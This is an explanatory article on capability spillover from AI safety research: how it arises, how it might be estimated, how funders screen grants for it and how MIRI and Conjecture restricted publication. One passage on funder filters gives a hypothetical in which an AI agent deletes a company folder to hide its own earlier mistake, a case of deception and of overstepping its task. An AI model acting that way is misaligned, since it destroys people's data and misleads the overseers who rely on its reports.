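# How to estimate whether an AI safety project will speed up AI capabilities

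## What capability spillover is and how it happens

Capability spillover is the advance in general AI capabilities that an AI safety project causes as a side effect. AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals their developers never intended. Some of this research also makes the systems better at ordinary work, and some safety researchers worry that a method that makes today's models safer could also bring more dangerous models sooner. Others in the field think the effect is tiny and that the worry mostly scares people away from useful research. Funders, laboratories and individual researchers have to take a position on this, often before a project has produced anything to measure.

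Many sources call capability spillover a "capabilities externality." Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain it with three models. Starting from model A, a researcher who wants a higher score on some safety measure can build model B, which beats A on safety alone, or model C, which beats A on both safety and general capabilities. The extra capability in model C is the externality. "General capabilities" means performance across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding, prediction and planning, rather than one narrow skill.

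Economists use the word "spillover" differently. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for instance, spillovers are benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it, and they are a reason to expect too little safety research. Capability spillover also affects outsiders, but it may harm them.

### Differential progress

Capability spillover may not be harmful overall, because greater capability can reduce some risks while increasing others. The online textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a stronger language model that gets better at avoiding harmful answers but may also get better at deceiving people. So when a project raises both safety and capability, its total effect on risk is unclear. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask safety researchers for differential progress, a gain in safety beyond what more capable models would have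 brought anyway.

Work on making models truthful can spill over into capabilities. A truthful model needs accuracy (its beliefs are correct), calibration (its confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty (it reports what it internally represents as true). Accuracy improves with nearly every new generation of models. A project that makes a model more truthful by making it more knowledgeable therefore mostly repeats what capability developers were already doing, while work on calibration or honesty is more likely to improve safety relative to capabilities.

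*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model from Carlsmith, which has a "safety range", roughly how capable a system people can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", how capable the best systems are. Safety research is supposed to extend the range, and spillover happens when it pushes the frontier out too. Speed matters because researchers use AI systems to do safety research. If developers replace each generation twice as fast, researchers get half as long with it. Official bodies have also adopted the goal of helping safety research keep pace with capabilities. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore called for this purpose.

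### The alignment tax and deliberate capability work

The alignment tax is the performance lost, or the extra money or time needed, because of a safety measure. It is negative when the measure improves performance as well as safety, and *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives such cases as a reason for capability researchers to take an interest in alignment. The tax compares one model with and without the measure, whereas spillover is how far the whole field has moved as a result. A method can have a negative tax and almost no spillover if every developer already has something as good. It can also have a positive tax and a large spillover if it slows down the model under study but gives somebody else the idea for a better design.

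Some people who care about safety build more capable models on purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2023 that safety research has to take place on "frontier" systems, the most capable of their day. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote the same year that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) checks this argument against 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, which a language model scored for how much they depended on frontier systems. Only 13, or 2.7%, needed a frontier model to establish their central result, though stronger models materially helped another 157. Among the most-cited quarter, 7.3% needed one. These counts don't measure what safety research would have lost if capabilities had stopped advancing, but they suggest that the argument applies to fewer projects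 than the two companies' statements imply.

A more capable model is the intended product of such work, so an assessor should record it that way, not as a side effect. The difference can be large. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) looked back on his years at OpenAI and saw the main argument for harm in safety-minded people helping to train large language models, rather than in the alignment method he had worked on there.

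A safety method can do harm without adding any capability. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour more precisely also help malicious people control it. This harm counts as misuse rather than capability spillover.

### The research in question

That alignment method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, a separate "reward model" learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Christiano pursued it from 2017 to 2020 as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could work productively on harder problems.

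Some of those harder problems fall under scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge. Debate builds directly on RLHF, since in both the model learns from the judgments of an expensive overseer.

Mechanistic interpretability means working out what computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. A typical finding is a "circuit", a small set of connected components that does one recognisable job. Many safety researchers hope to use such findings to detect deception that isn't visible in a model's outward behaviour.

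Evals are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and developers often use them to decide whether it is safe to release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates tests of dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of cyberattacks or skill at AI research, from tests of propensity, which measure how likely the system is to use them. According to the paper, current tests are too weak to rule out any given harmful capability.

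### How spillover happens

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways interpretability research can advance capabilities, and all three apply to other safety work.

The most obvious route is a direct technical insight, where the safety method itself makes models better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable; the best case they cite gained interpretability with almost no loss of capability. But they could imagine a breakthrough on superposition, in which networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, leading to designs that need a tenth of the computing power. The link to capabilities is more direct for RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on user preferences over summaries, answers and code can amount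 to training for general intelligence.

A safety result can also motivate someone else's capability work without improving capabilities itself. Anthropic's interpretability researchers described "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Two later capability papers cited that work as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed this to Hobbhahn and Chan.

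Tools built for safety research can also speed up capability work. For example, a developer who can reliably tell whether a network has learned a certain concept can try more versions of the training in a week. The key question is whether the tool helps capability work more than safety work, and there is some reason to fear that it will. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which deals with AI systems that do AI research, notes that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. The same reasoning applies to tools, since shorter experiments help most when researchers can tell immediately whether an experiment worked.

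Safety work can make a product more useful, which draws investment that then goes into larger models. Most arguments about RLHF and ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022, concern this route. The model only has to become pleasant and reliable enough for people to pay for it. It doesn't have to get better at reasoning or planning, so tests of general capability run before and after the safety training would miss the effect.

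When a safety team builds a test of whether a model can run machine-learning experiments on its own, as an early warning, it also gives developers a score they can try to raise. Hobbhahn and Chan describe a related harm, in which developers train against a test for deception until their models pass it without being honest. That ruins the test but adds little capability, because spillover requires a test of a skill that developers want anyway.

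The last route is through people changing jobs. For example, a safety grant may pay for the doctorate of a student who then joins a team that trains larger models. Researchers also move from capabilities to safety. An academic at the University of Melbourne, replying to Hobbhahn and Chan, pointed out that the same people can do either kind of research and will publish something regardless. He counts it as progress if colleagues who now write capability papers move to interpretability, even to its dual-use parts.

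### What an estimate has to contain

To estimate spillover, an assessor needs four quantities: the probability that the project affects capabilities, the size of that effect, its replaceability, and its date. Replaceability is the chance that someone else would have produced the same result soon anyway. The assessor has to compare the date of the effect with the date the same capability would have arrived without the project.

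The probability and size of spillover are hard to estimate. Hobbhahn and Chan stress that the effects of research findings are heavy-tailed, meaning that most findings change nothing and a few change a great deal. Five harmless publications are therefore poor evidence that a sixth, more fundamental one will be harmless too. Still, people can at least look for these effects by training a model with and without the method, or by tracing who cited a paper and why.

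Nobody can observe replaceability, because it depends on what would have happened without the project. The closest substitute is to check whether other groups were independently reaching the same result, but AI research has few independent groups. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was not about to appear anyway, since no other capability-focused lab had set it up before ChatGPT except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Christiano answered that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that the researcher whose team built ChatGPT would have found this or something equally good. Both knew the field and the people in it, yet Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

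The timing of spillover is hard to estimate for two reasons. First, according to another reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, people often learn what an insight is useful for only years after its publication, once the field has worked through it. Second, a capability that arrives a month early does not necessarily bring everything after it forward by a month. Christiano thinks that holding RLHF back would have left people underestimating their models for longer, with faster and more abrupt progress once they noticed. If he is right, that later progress would have made up some of the delay, so RLHF's lasting speed-up is smaller than its initial one.

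*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues the opposite, that a small early push could bring the catastrophe much closer because progress compounds. As a commenter pointed out, the essay's exponential curve does not support this conclusion. If capability doubles every year, a one-off jump of 10% brings every later threshold forward by about seven weeks, whether the jump comes in the first year or the fifth. An early push matters more than a later one only if growth is faster than exponential, for example because better AI speeds up AI research. Growth could well be that fast, but the claim needs separate evidence.

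### Deciding what to do about it

People who agree on all four quantities can still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they apply different decision rules.

The strictest policy is to avoid any spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this to "more precautionary" researchers because plenty of important safety problems do not require advances in general capabilities, and capability work is in no danger of being neglected. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that capability work brings money and prestige, so people will always find plausible excuses for it, and only an overwhelming case should count. The commenter who objected to the curve objected to this too, because he thought social pressure among alignment researchers runs mostly towards caution.

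Under a looser rule, the project only has to improve the ratio of safety to capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer this as the general standard, but they use "ratio" informally and give no formula.

The remaining rule is to maximise expected net benefit by weighing the safety gained against the harm of dangerous capabilities arriving earlier. Christiano defends RLHF this way, as does Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan collected. Nanda calls "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard if the field is to grow. Of the three rules, only this one uses all four quantities, including the two nobody can observe. That is a decent practical argument for the cruder rules, even for someone who thinks net benefit is what ultimately matters.

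The rules can give very different results. In an invented example, a team's method raises a model's score on an honesty test from 40 to 50 and its score on a general capability test from 80 to 82.

- The rule against any spillover rejects the project, because capability went up.
- The ratio rule accepts it, because safety divided by capability rises from 0.50 to 0.61.
- The net-benefit rule needs more numbers. Say the assessor values the honesty gain at 10 units, and expects the capability gain to bring dangerous systems forward by a week, at a cost of 15. The project loses 5 units, and the assessor rejects it. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that a commercial laboratory was about to find the same capability gain, without the honesty gain. The expected cost drops to 6, the project comes out 4 units ahead, and the assessor accepts it.

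Replaceability helps the project here because it applies only to the capability gain. If the other laboratory would also have produced the honesty gain, the benefit would shrink by the same 60%, and the project would again do more harm than good.

The ratio rule also has a weakness, because its result depends on the score from which the assessor starts counting capability. If the assessor counts from the level of last year's model, which scored 75, the same two-point gain becomes a rise from 5 to 7. The ratio then falls from 8 to about 7.1, so the project that passed before now fails.

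## How funders screen projects for capability spillover

Funders usually have to judge spillover from a few pages of plans, before anybody has trained a model or run a test. In most of their published calls for proposals, they don't ask applicants about spillover. Some calls exclude work whose main purpose is to make AI more capable. One funder, Coefficient Giving, discussed the risk in one of its calls and decided to accept it. None of the published criteria below requires an estimate of how much a project might speed up capabilities or commits the funder to measuring the effect afterwards.

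### What the calls require

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety research. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety work in five months and asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest. A separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, lists 21 research areas with detailed conditions. For example, methods for making a model forget dangerous facts had to be tested against an attacker with full access to the model's weights. Neither document has a condition about speeding up capabilities. Open Philanthropy's staff may still have raised the subject in private, since they promised to discuss their "biggest concerns and uncertainties" further with applicants for larger grants.

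In a few places, a gain in capability counted in a proposal's favour. One of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas was the practical use of "white-box" techniques, which rely on access to a model's internals. The suggested uses included getting the best possible performance out of a model during a capability test, for instance by finding and removing "noise" in its weights. Open Philanthropy noted that strong versions of this could work as "post-training capability augmentation". Among proposals for entirely new ways of training AI, it preferred those with some chance of matching the computing efficiency of current methods. That preference is reasonable, because developers are unlikely to adopt a safe system that costs far more to train. But an efficient new training method is also the sort of result that capability teams would want.

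A second 2025 call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, has no spillover condition either. Its list of research topics does include guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into "optimization targets". Applicants could therefore get funding to study this route to spillover, but those proposing a new benchmark did not have to discuss it.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, covers this issue most fully. Coefficient Giving said its grants might accelerate capabilities by generating useful training data or by encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged the net effect "more likely to be positive" because it was spending a modest amount, about $8–10 million, on downstream tasks rather than fundamental improvements to models. It also expected the tools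 to make models more transparent and better calibrated, and it scoped the call to avoid rewarding agentic or deceptive abilities.

The modest budget is the weakest part of this argument. If most findings change nothing and a few change a great deal, as Hobbhahn and Chan argue, the size of a grant is a poor predictor of its effect. The worry about benchmarks is also hard to reconcile with another part of the call, where Coefficient Giving hoped that evaluations of sound reasoning would start a "race to the top" among developers. In that race, developers would still be chasing benchmarks, though ones the funder favors. This is harmless if developers can raise a model's score for truthfulness or consistency without making it better at everything else, but Coefficient Giving didn't ask applicants to show that this was possible.

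Coefficient Giving could have made a stronger case from replaceability. It thought frontier models might match the best human forecasters before 2030 even without special training. In that case, a funded forecasting system would bring the ability forward only a little, which would also reduce the benefit of the grant.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation problems involving AI, has the strictest wording. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics*, written for a funding call on safety among many interacting AI agents, rules out work that has no clear safety motivation and mainly seeks to make AI agents more capable, alone or together, or better at cooperating in general. It also excludes projects that mainly deliver better performance, with safety analysis in a minor role or added afterwards, "regardless of framing". A reviewer therefore has to consider what the project will produce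 as well as the applicant's motivation.

The Future of Life Institute applies a looser version of the same test to its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. Improving the "general competence" of AI systems, for example through better generative modelling, does not automatically count as safety research, but it can if the student has a coherent plan for using the work to minimise existential risk. Fellows must also pledge to donate half their gross pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build human-level or superhuman AI and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the pledge applies even to jobs on their safety teams. The institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme.

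Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds scientific research, has no clause on capability spillover in its call for proposals, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). The call excludes topics such as near-term product engineering and "generic capability evaluations" with no clear link to safety. The selection criteria include whether there is a plausible argument that the project will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI, but not whether the project might add risks. The research agenda includes the question of whether giving AI systems a richer internal model of the world makes them more robust or mainly better at getting around constraints, but an applicant proposing to build such a system would not have to answer it first.

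| Call | Criterion on capabilities | Who applies it | Number requested | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety, 2025 | None on spillover | Its own grant evaluators | No | None stated |
| Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations, 2025 | None on spillover; prefers tests of specific dangerous skills | Its own staff, sometimes with outside advisers | No | None stated |
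| Coefficient Giving, forecasting and reasoning, closed 2026 | Funder weighed spillover for the whole programme | Its forecasting team | No | None stated |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, multi-agent safety | Excludes work primarily on capabilities without a clear safety motivation | Not stated in the exclusion list | No | None stated |
| Future of Life Institute, PhD fellowships | General competence counts only within a coherent safety plan | Not stated | No | Pledge on later employment; no check on the research |
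| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI, 2026 | None on spillover; excludes generic capability evaluations | Staff and external reviewers | No | None stated |

### Filters that work indirectly

Some funding conditions can reduce spillover even though the funder adopted them for other reasons. For research on inputs that lead a model to break its developer's rules, Open Philanthropy required "competent violations", in which the model effectively pursued an undesirable goal over several steps or across different situations. Inventing a fact, misunderstanding the request or getting derailed halfway through a harmless task did not qualify. Open Philanthropy expected such failures to go away as models became more capable in general.

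Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's files and deletes a folder it should have kept. If it misread the folder's name, the fix is a model that reads better, which developers are already working on. If it read the name correctly and deleted the folder to hide an earlier mistake, a more capable model might hide mistakes better, so the researcher has to change what the model is trying to do. By asking for projects on the second kind of failure, Open Philanthropy steered money away from problems whose natural solution is a more capable model.

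The filter is narrow, though. Open Philanthropy required competent violations in only one research area. In two others, on hidden triggers for bad behaviour and on new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour, such violations were a bonus. The condition also covers only the failure under study, not the tools used to study it. A team could satisfy it and still build a much better agent in order to have something competent enough to misbehave.

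Other filters are meant to keep funders from paying for work companies would do anyway. Applicants who wanted to train models to reason more in readable text had to go further than companies already had an incentive to go. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that it tries not to fund work that would probably happen soon without its support, and that it would be unlikely to back research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents. Schmidt Sciences similarly argues in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that companies often have weaker incentives to do basic safety science than to improve capabilities and products.

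The three standard headings Coefficient Giving uses to assess possible projects are importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with one of the funder's programme officers. None of them is specifically about harm.

If a funder screens for neglectedness, choosing work that few others are doing, the projects it funds are less likely to have commercial uses. But if a neglected project does have them, finding them speeds up capabilities more, because nobody else was about to find them.

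- The first is close to what companies already do. It has a 50% chance of producing the result, but there is a 90% chance that somebody else would have found it soon anyway. The expected speed-up is 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2 weeks.
- The second is neglected. It has only a 10% chance of producing the result, and only a 20% chance that somebody else would have found it. The expected speed-up is 0.1 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.32 weeks.

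The project that looks safer has the larger expected spillover, but it may still be the better grant because its safety benefits are also harder to replace. A funder can't treat "no company would pay for this" as evidence that spillover will be small.

The capability evaluations call also filters projects indirectly. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of their general precursors, so it favored a test of cyberattack skill over a test of coding, and preferred a test of the hardest steps in a cyberattack to either. This preference was meant to make measurements of danger more accurate, but it also made grantees less likely to give developers another general coding benchmark to optimize for. Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to keep a representative set of test questions private when they published a benchmark, which makes it harder to train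 on the answers.

However, the first capability on Open Philanthropy's list was AI research, and the funder acknowledged that developers have strong economic incentives to make their models better at it. Because this skill is both dangerous and commercially attractive, a preference for dangerous skills doesn't screen it out. Some of the bonus criteria could also increase the risk of spillover. Open Philanthropy liked tasks with fine-grained scores and opportunities for feedback. These help evaluators see partial progress, which would also help a developer train on similar tasks.

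Funders can also increase spillover by requiring research to be relevant to real systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation excludes "toy systems" from its multi-agent call and expects researchers to work with frontier-model agents under realistic conditions. Findings from such work are more likely to apply to the systems people use, but any performance improvements also need less further work before they can be used in a product.

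### What the Long-Term Future Fund does in practice

Calls for proposals contain little about how funders assess the applications they receive. Somewhat more is known about the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many fairly small grants for AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term future, because its managers have discussed their habits in public. In 2023 a prospective donor wrote that they would have given $300,000–400,000 if they had not worried that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities. Linch Zhang, one of the fund's grantmakers, replied that he could not promise a donation was definitely net positive, because that would not be true.

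Zhang doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could take an action with more than about a 60 or 70% chance of being net positive. This figure was a guess, and he asked readers not to rely on it. He thought even ten years of reflection couldn't raise it much above 90%. He said the most obvious way for the fund's projects to do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety. But his estimate covers every way a grant can backfire, including wasted talent and grantees with bad judgment, so it doesn't mean that 30 or 40% of safety grants cause harmful spillover.

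Zhang said managers were "pretty conscious" of spillover but differed over how much weight to give it. He mostly evaluated grants in other fields, but tried to flag downside risks in alignment grants when he saw them. He said that possibly none of his flags had been about capabilities, and that they were more often about interpersonal harm or professional integrity. Another manager worried a great deal about spillover and tried to counteract it in their own evaluations, but handled only a small minority of the evaluations. So in 2023, how carefully an application was screened for spillover seems to have depended on which manager evaluated it.

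The fund was weaker on following up. Zhang admitted that it had not tracked its harmful grants very well, and that he could not have listed the ten worst with an estimate of the damage. He said the fund was working on this, but it isn't clear how far it has got. In a later post, the Long-Term Future Fund described nine lightly fictionalised grants close to its funding threshold. One was $65,000 for a benchmark of goal-directed behaviour in language models, which could plausibly cause spillover if developers want more goal-directed models. Each description covers the plan, the applicant's record and the cost, but none mentions capability spillover. The descriptions are short summaries for potential donors, so the managers may well have discussed spillover among themselves.

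The missing list of worst grants matters because one very harmful grant can outweigh the good done by many others. Zhang compared a fund's grants to a series of slightly favourable coin tosses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fund makes 100 independent grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. The chance that the good outweighs the harm overall is about 97%. If one of the 100 grants instead does 30 units of harm, that chance drops to about 15%.

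Zhang thought it reasonably likely that one or a few grants would dominate in this way. He also expected that if one grant went wrong, others would too, because the same managers chose them based on the same view of which research helps. If that view is badly mistaken, making more grants doesn't provide much protection. If he is right, a screen is most useful when it catches the rare grant with a very large effect. A fund that hasn't identified its worst past grants has little evidence of what such a grant looks like.

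### What a test of intentions catches

The clearest exclusion clauses, those of the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, start from the purpose of the work. The history of the field offers some support for this approach. In the same 2023 exchange, a manager who had recently handled more of the fund's AI safety evaluations than anyone else argued that most capability advances made in the name of AI safety came from people trying to advance capabilities. He gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example, and thought the only exception was a few people doing applied work on RLHF. He also guessed that research aimed at a goal is perhaps ten times as effective as research that only touches on it. If he is right, a funder who turns away deliberate capability work avoids the largest historical source of harm.

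But that work mostly didn't depend on safety grants. Zhang's main examples were the founding of DeepMind by people worried about AI safety, and an introduction that led to its first investor, Peter Thiel. No exclusion clause in a call for academic proposals would have stopped either. The clause does stop ordinary machine-learning projects that open with a paragraph about safety, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's second sentence is well suited to screening these out. Some of the rejected projects would have done no harm, because companies were about to produce the same thing.

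The test works less well on methods that serve both purposes. For example, a team might train AI agents to negotiate without deceiving each other and find that the agents also reach better deals. The project would pass the first part of the foundation's test because its safety motivation is clear. Whether it passed the second part would depend on which result the reviewer considered primary, and the applicant could influence that by choosing which result to put first. RLHF would have been a hard case for the same reason, since Christiano pursued it for safety and it also made models more useful.

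Funders can't tell from a project's purpose how other people will use its results. Anthropic's work on induction heads was interpretability research, and its main contribution was not a better-performing system, but it later motivated two capability papers. None of the exclusion clauses in the table would have ruled it out. Similarly, the Cooperative AI Foundation excludes commercial product development but welcomes open tools and frameworks, which capability researchers can use as freely as anyone else.

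These calls also do little about people changing jobs, which only the Future of Life Institute's pledge addresses. The pledge discourages such moves without requiring anyone to estimate the harm, but it ends after two years and doesn't cover published results. The Long-Term Future Fund manager who defended the field's record thought a shortage of grants was sending people to the laboratories. He knew of people interviewing for capability teams at Anthropic because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety, and he suspected that many would not join those teams if they had independent funding. Zhang agreed about the strongest candidates, but with more money he also wanted to fund training for less established people, and he expected those grants to carry a higher risk of spillover.

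Funders could find out more without much extra work. No call in the table requires anything like the "x-risk sheets" that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed, in which researchers answer a short set of questions about a project's effects on risk. Open Philanthropy suggested that new evaluations of competent violations should ideally also measure any loss of general capability. The same measurement would also show any gain, so a funder could ask grantees to report the change in either direction. To learn about effects that come from other people using the work, the funder would have to check a few years later who had used it and for what.

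## How laboratories and researchers decide what to publish

Once a project has produced a result, the researchers have to decide who should see it. They know more than the funder did because they have the result itself. But they can't take it back once it is online, because other people will keep copies. Some safety researchers therefore practise differential publishing, which means sharing a result less widely the more it could advance capabilities. They call a result that seems too risky to share an "infohazard", meaning true information whose spread could cause harm.

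### Choosing an audience

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan described four audiences with whom researchers can share their work. They were writing during a debate that began with H3, a language-model design whose developers had drawn on Anthropic's work on induction heads. The smallest audience is a few trusted people who receive a private document. The second is the readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment. The third is reached through arXiv, the free repository where AI researchers usually post their papers first, and the fourth through a major conference. Each step takes more effort and reaches more people, but a larger share of them want to make AI more capable.

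Hobbhahn and Chan think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from sharing research with a fairly small community of people working on similar topics. A forum post can reach many of them. Publishing more widely also brings recruits, outside criticism and citations, which matter a lot to some authors. Academics get little credit for blog posts, and newcomers aren't sent private documents.

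Results can also spread from one tier to a wider one. For example, Neel Nanda posted work on "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. A Twitter thread about the work went viral, and the work spread through academic interpretability groups. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend caution at first because a researcher can always share a result more widely later but can't take it back from people who have seen it.

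They offer a rule of thumb for how much caution a result needs, based on its type. Foundational insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can lead to new designs or training methods. Methods for detecting something inside a network carry less risk. One such method is a probe, a small classifier that detects whether the network represents a given concept. A project that finds one more circuit of a familiar kind carries very little risk. They also tell people on a first project without a mentor not to worry much, because such projects are very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

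Hobbhahn and Chan also think an interpretability result's potential to advance capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If so, researchers who follow this rule will publish their least useful work most freely. Sorting results by type then does little to show the balance of benefit and harm, which researchers can influence mainly by choosing who reads the results. The rule is still a decent guide to how much is at stake, and so to how much time a researcher should spend on the decision.

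### The policies of MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked mainly on alignment theory, made secrecy its default in 2018. Under the policy in its *2018 Update* (2018), most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction to dangerous research it had seen.

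MIRI thought it was very hard to predict what basic research would lead to. Interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for every result instead of a single number, makes a computer's calculations more trustworthy but no faster. MIRI would happily have published an alignment theory like that as widely as possible. But its theories might instead have resembled probability theory, which the people who developed machine learning relied on heavily, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own theories would resemble, partly because an insight might lead to new ideas five or ten years later.

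The policy also let researchers share an idea internally and consider spillover only when someone proposed a wider release. Previously, a careful researcher would worry about an idea's consequences before mentioning it to colleagues. MIRI considered the change a large benefit. Its researchers, including the update's author, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas they had not yet checked for capability implications, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. These reports come from people who already favoured the policy, but the effect is plausible and would apply to any group that expects its staff to screen their own thoughts.

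MIRI expected withholding its research to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers, getting feedback from outsiders and raising money would all be harder, and MIRI would help other people's research less. Releasing a result late also gives others less time to build on it, and somebody may duplicate the work in the meantime. MIRI still expected that, on net, withholding research would significantly speed up its own work.

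Outsiders can't easily check that prediction. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet at the time but produced essentially nothing. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, though MIRI had expected to lose outside feedback by working in secret. The predicted trouble with donors did arise, as one reader complained that MIRI had withheld most of its work and was now asking the public for money without listing what it had done. The employee replied that fear of speeding up AI explained the closed research but not the missing list, which had more to do with keeping the freedom to try odd projects.

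Conjecture, an alignment company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, wrote much more detailed rules. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could directly advance the capabilities of very general AI, and explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. It names five presumptive infohazards. Three are code, techniques and specific theories for training networks faster. The other two are the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training, and the fact that it is interested in one. Either fact could draw other developers' attention to a public idea they had overlooked.

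The process starts when a project does, well before there is anything to publish. The project lead and an "infohazard coordinator", who was Leahy, go through what the project covers, what people have already written down, who knows about it and who needs to. They then pick one of three levels:

- **Secret** information goes only to named individuals, whose names appear on a written list.
- **Private** information goes to a group with fuzzier edges, such as the whole company or part of the alignment field.
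- **Public** information can go to anyone.

Anyone at Conjecture could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Moving a project from secret to private later required the agreement of all its members and the coordinator. Moving it from private to public required the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job.

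Conjecture kept its circles small because it calculated how likely a larger group was to leak. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and their slips are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* goes further and concludes from the same risk of leaks that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everybody. This would rule out Conjecture's first two levels and Hobbhahn and Chan's private documents.

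Keeping a result secret can be worthwhile even if it eventually leaks. If a faster training method leaks after a year, and nobody else has found it by then, other developers still get it a year late. Temporary secrecy doesn't protect against information that would be just as harmful whenever it got out. Spillover mostly affects when capabilities arrive, so the likelihood of leaks is a weaker objection to secrecy here than it would be for the recipe for a pathogen.

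A more practical weakness of the policy is that it specifies who must agree to a release but leaves most of the judgment about what is dangerous to the coordinator and the project lead. Its five examples all concern faster training, but a project must start as secret if it could "conceivably" lead to progress in capabilities, which covers a great deal of alignment research. Needing the coordinator for so many decisions can also delay the work. A team might wait weeks for permission to show a draft to an outsider whose advice could have saved it months.

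Neither policy has a direct successor, and both MIRI and Leahy have turned to public advocacy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, although some technical research would continue. In the 2025 discussion, the employee who answered the donor said MIRI had adopted the closed default "years ago", so it is unclear whether the default still applies to that research. Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was coming to an end, and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI.

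### The argument over secrecy

Nate Soares, who led MIRI when it adopted its policy, would like to see a large interpretability community that shares its findings freely, but only among its members. Members would promise not to use the research to advance capabilities until people understand intelligence well enough to do so wisely. He doesn't think the field has to close yet, because he guesses that it is still far from insights that would make AI much more capable and that closing it now would stunt its growth. But he expects that if interpretability gets good enough to make a strategic difference, it will lead to serious capability improvements first, so researchers would have to stop sharing their work publicly before it helps with safety. He considers it much more important to stop publishing direct capability research.

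It is hard to know when that point has come, and Soares gives no threshold. A field used to publishing everything also can't become secretive quickly, so Lucius, a contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, wanted to start preparing early. He pointed out that organisations had hardly any infrastructure for sharing sensitive findings with each other, and suggested nondisclosure agreements and vetting, or at least informal promises of confidentiality. If researchers wait, they might have to build this infrastructure when they have the least time to do it.

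Nanda thinks choosing what to research matters more than choosing whether to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, he thinks its author should probably have worked on something else. He wants a field that values understanding models, where nobody gains status by raising a metric, and he is "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis" because interpretability seems crucial and researchers aren't yet good at it. Before publication, he would still ask whether the result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He considers it too hard, and too paralysing, to trace indirect effects such as a later insight that builds on a paper.

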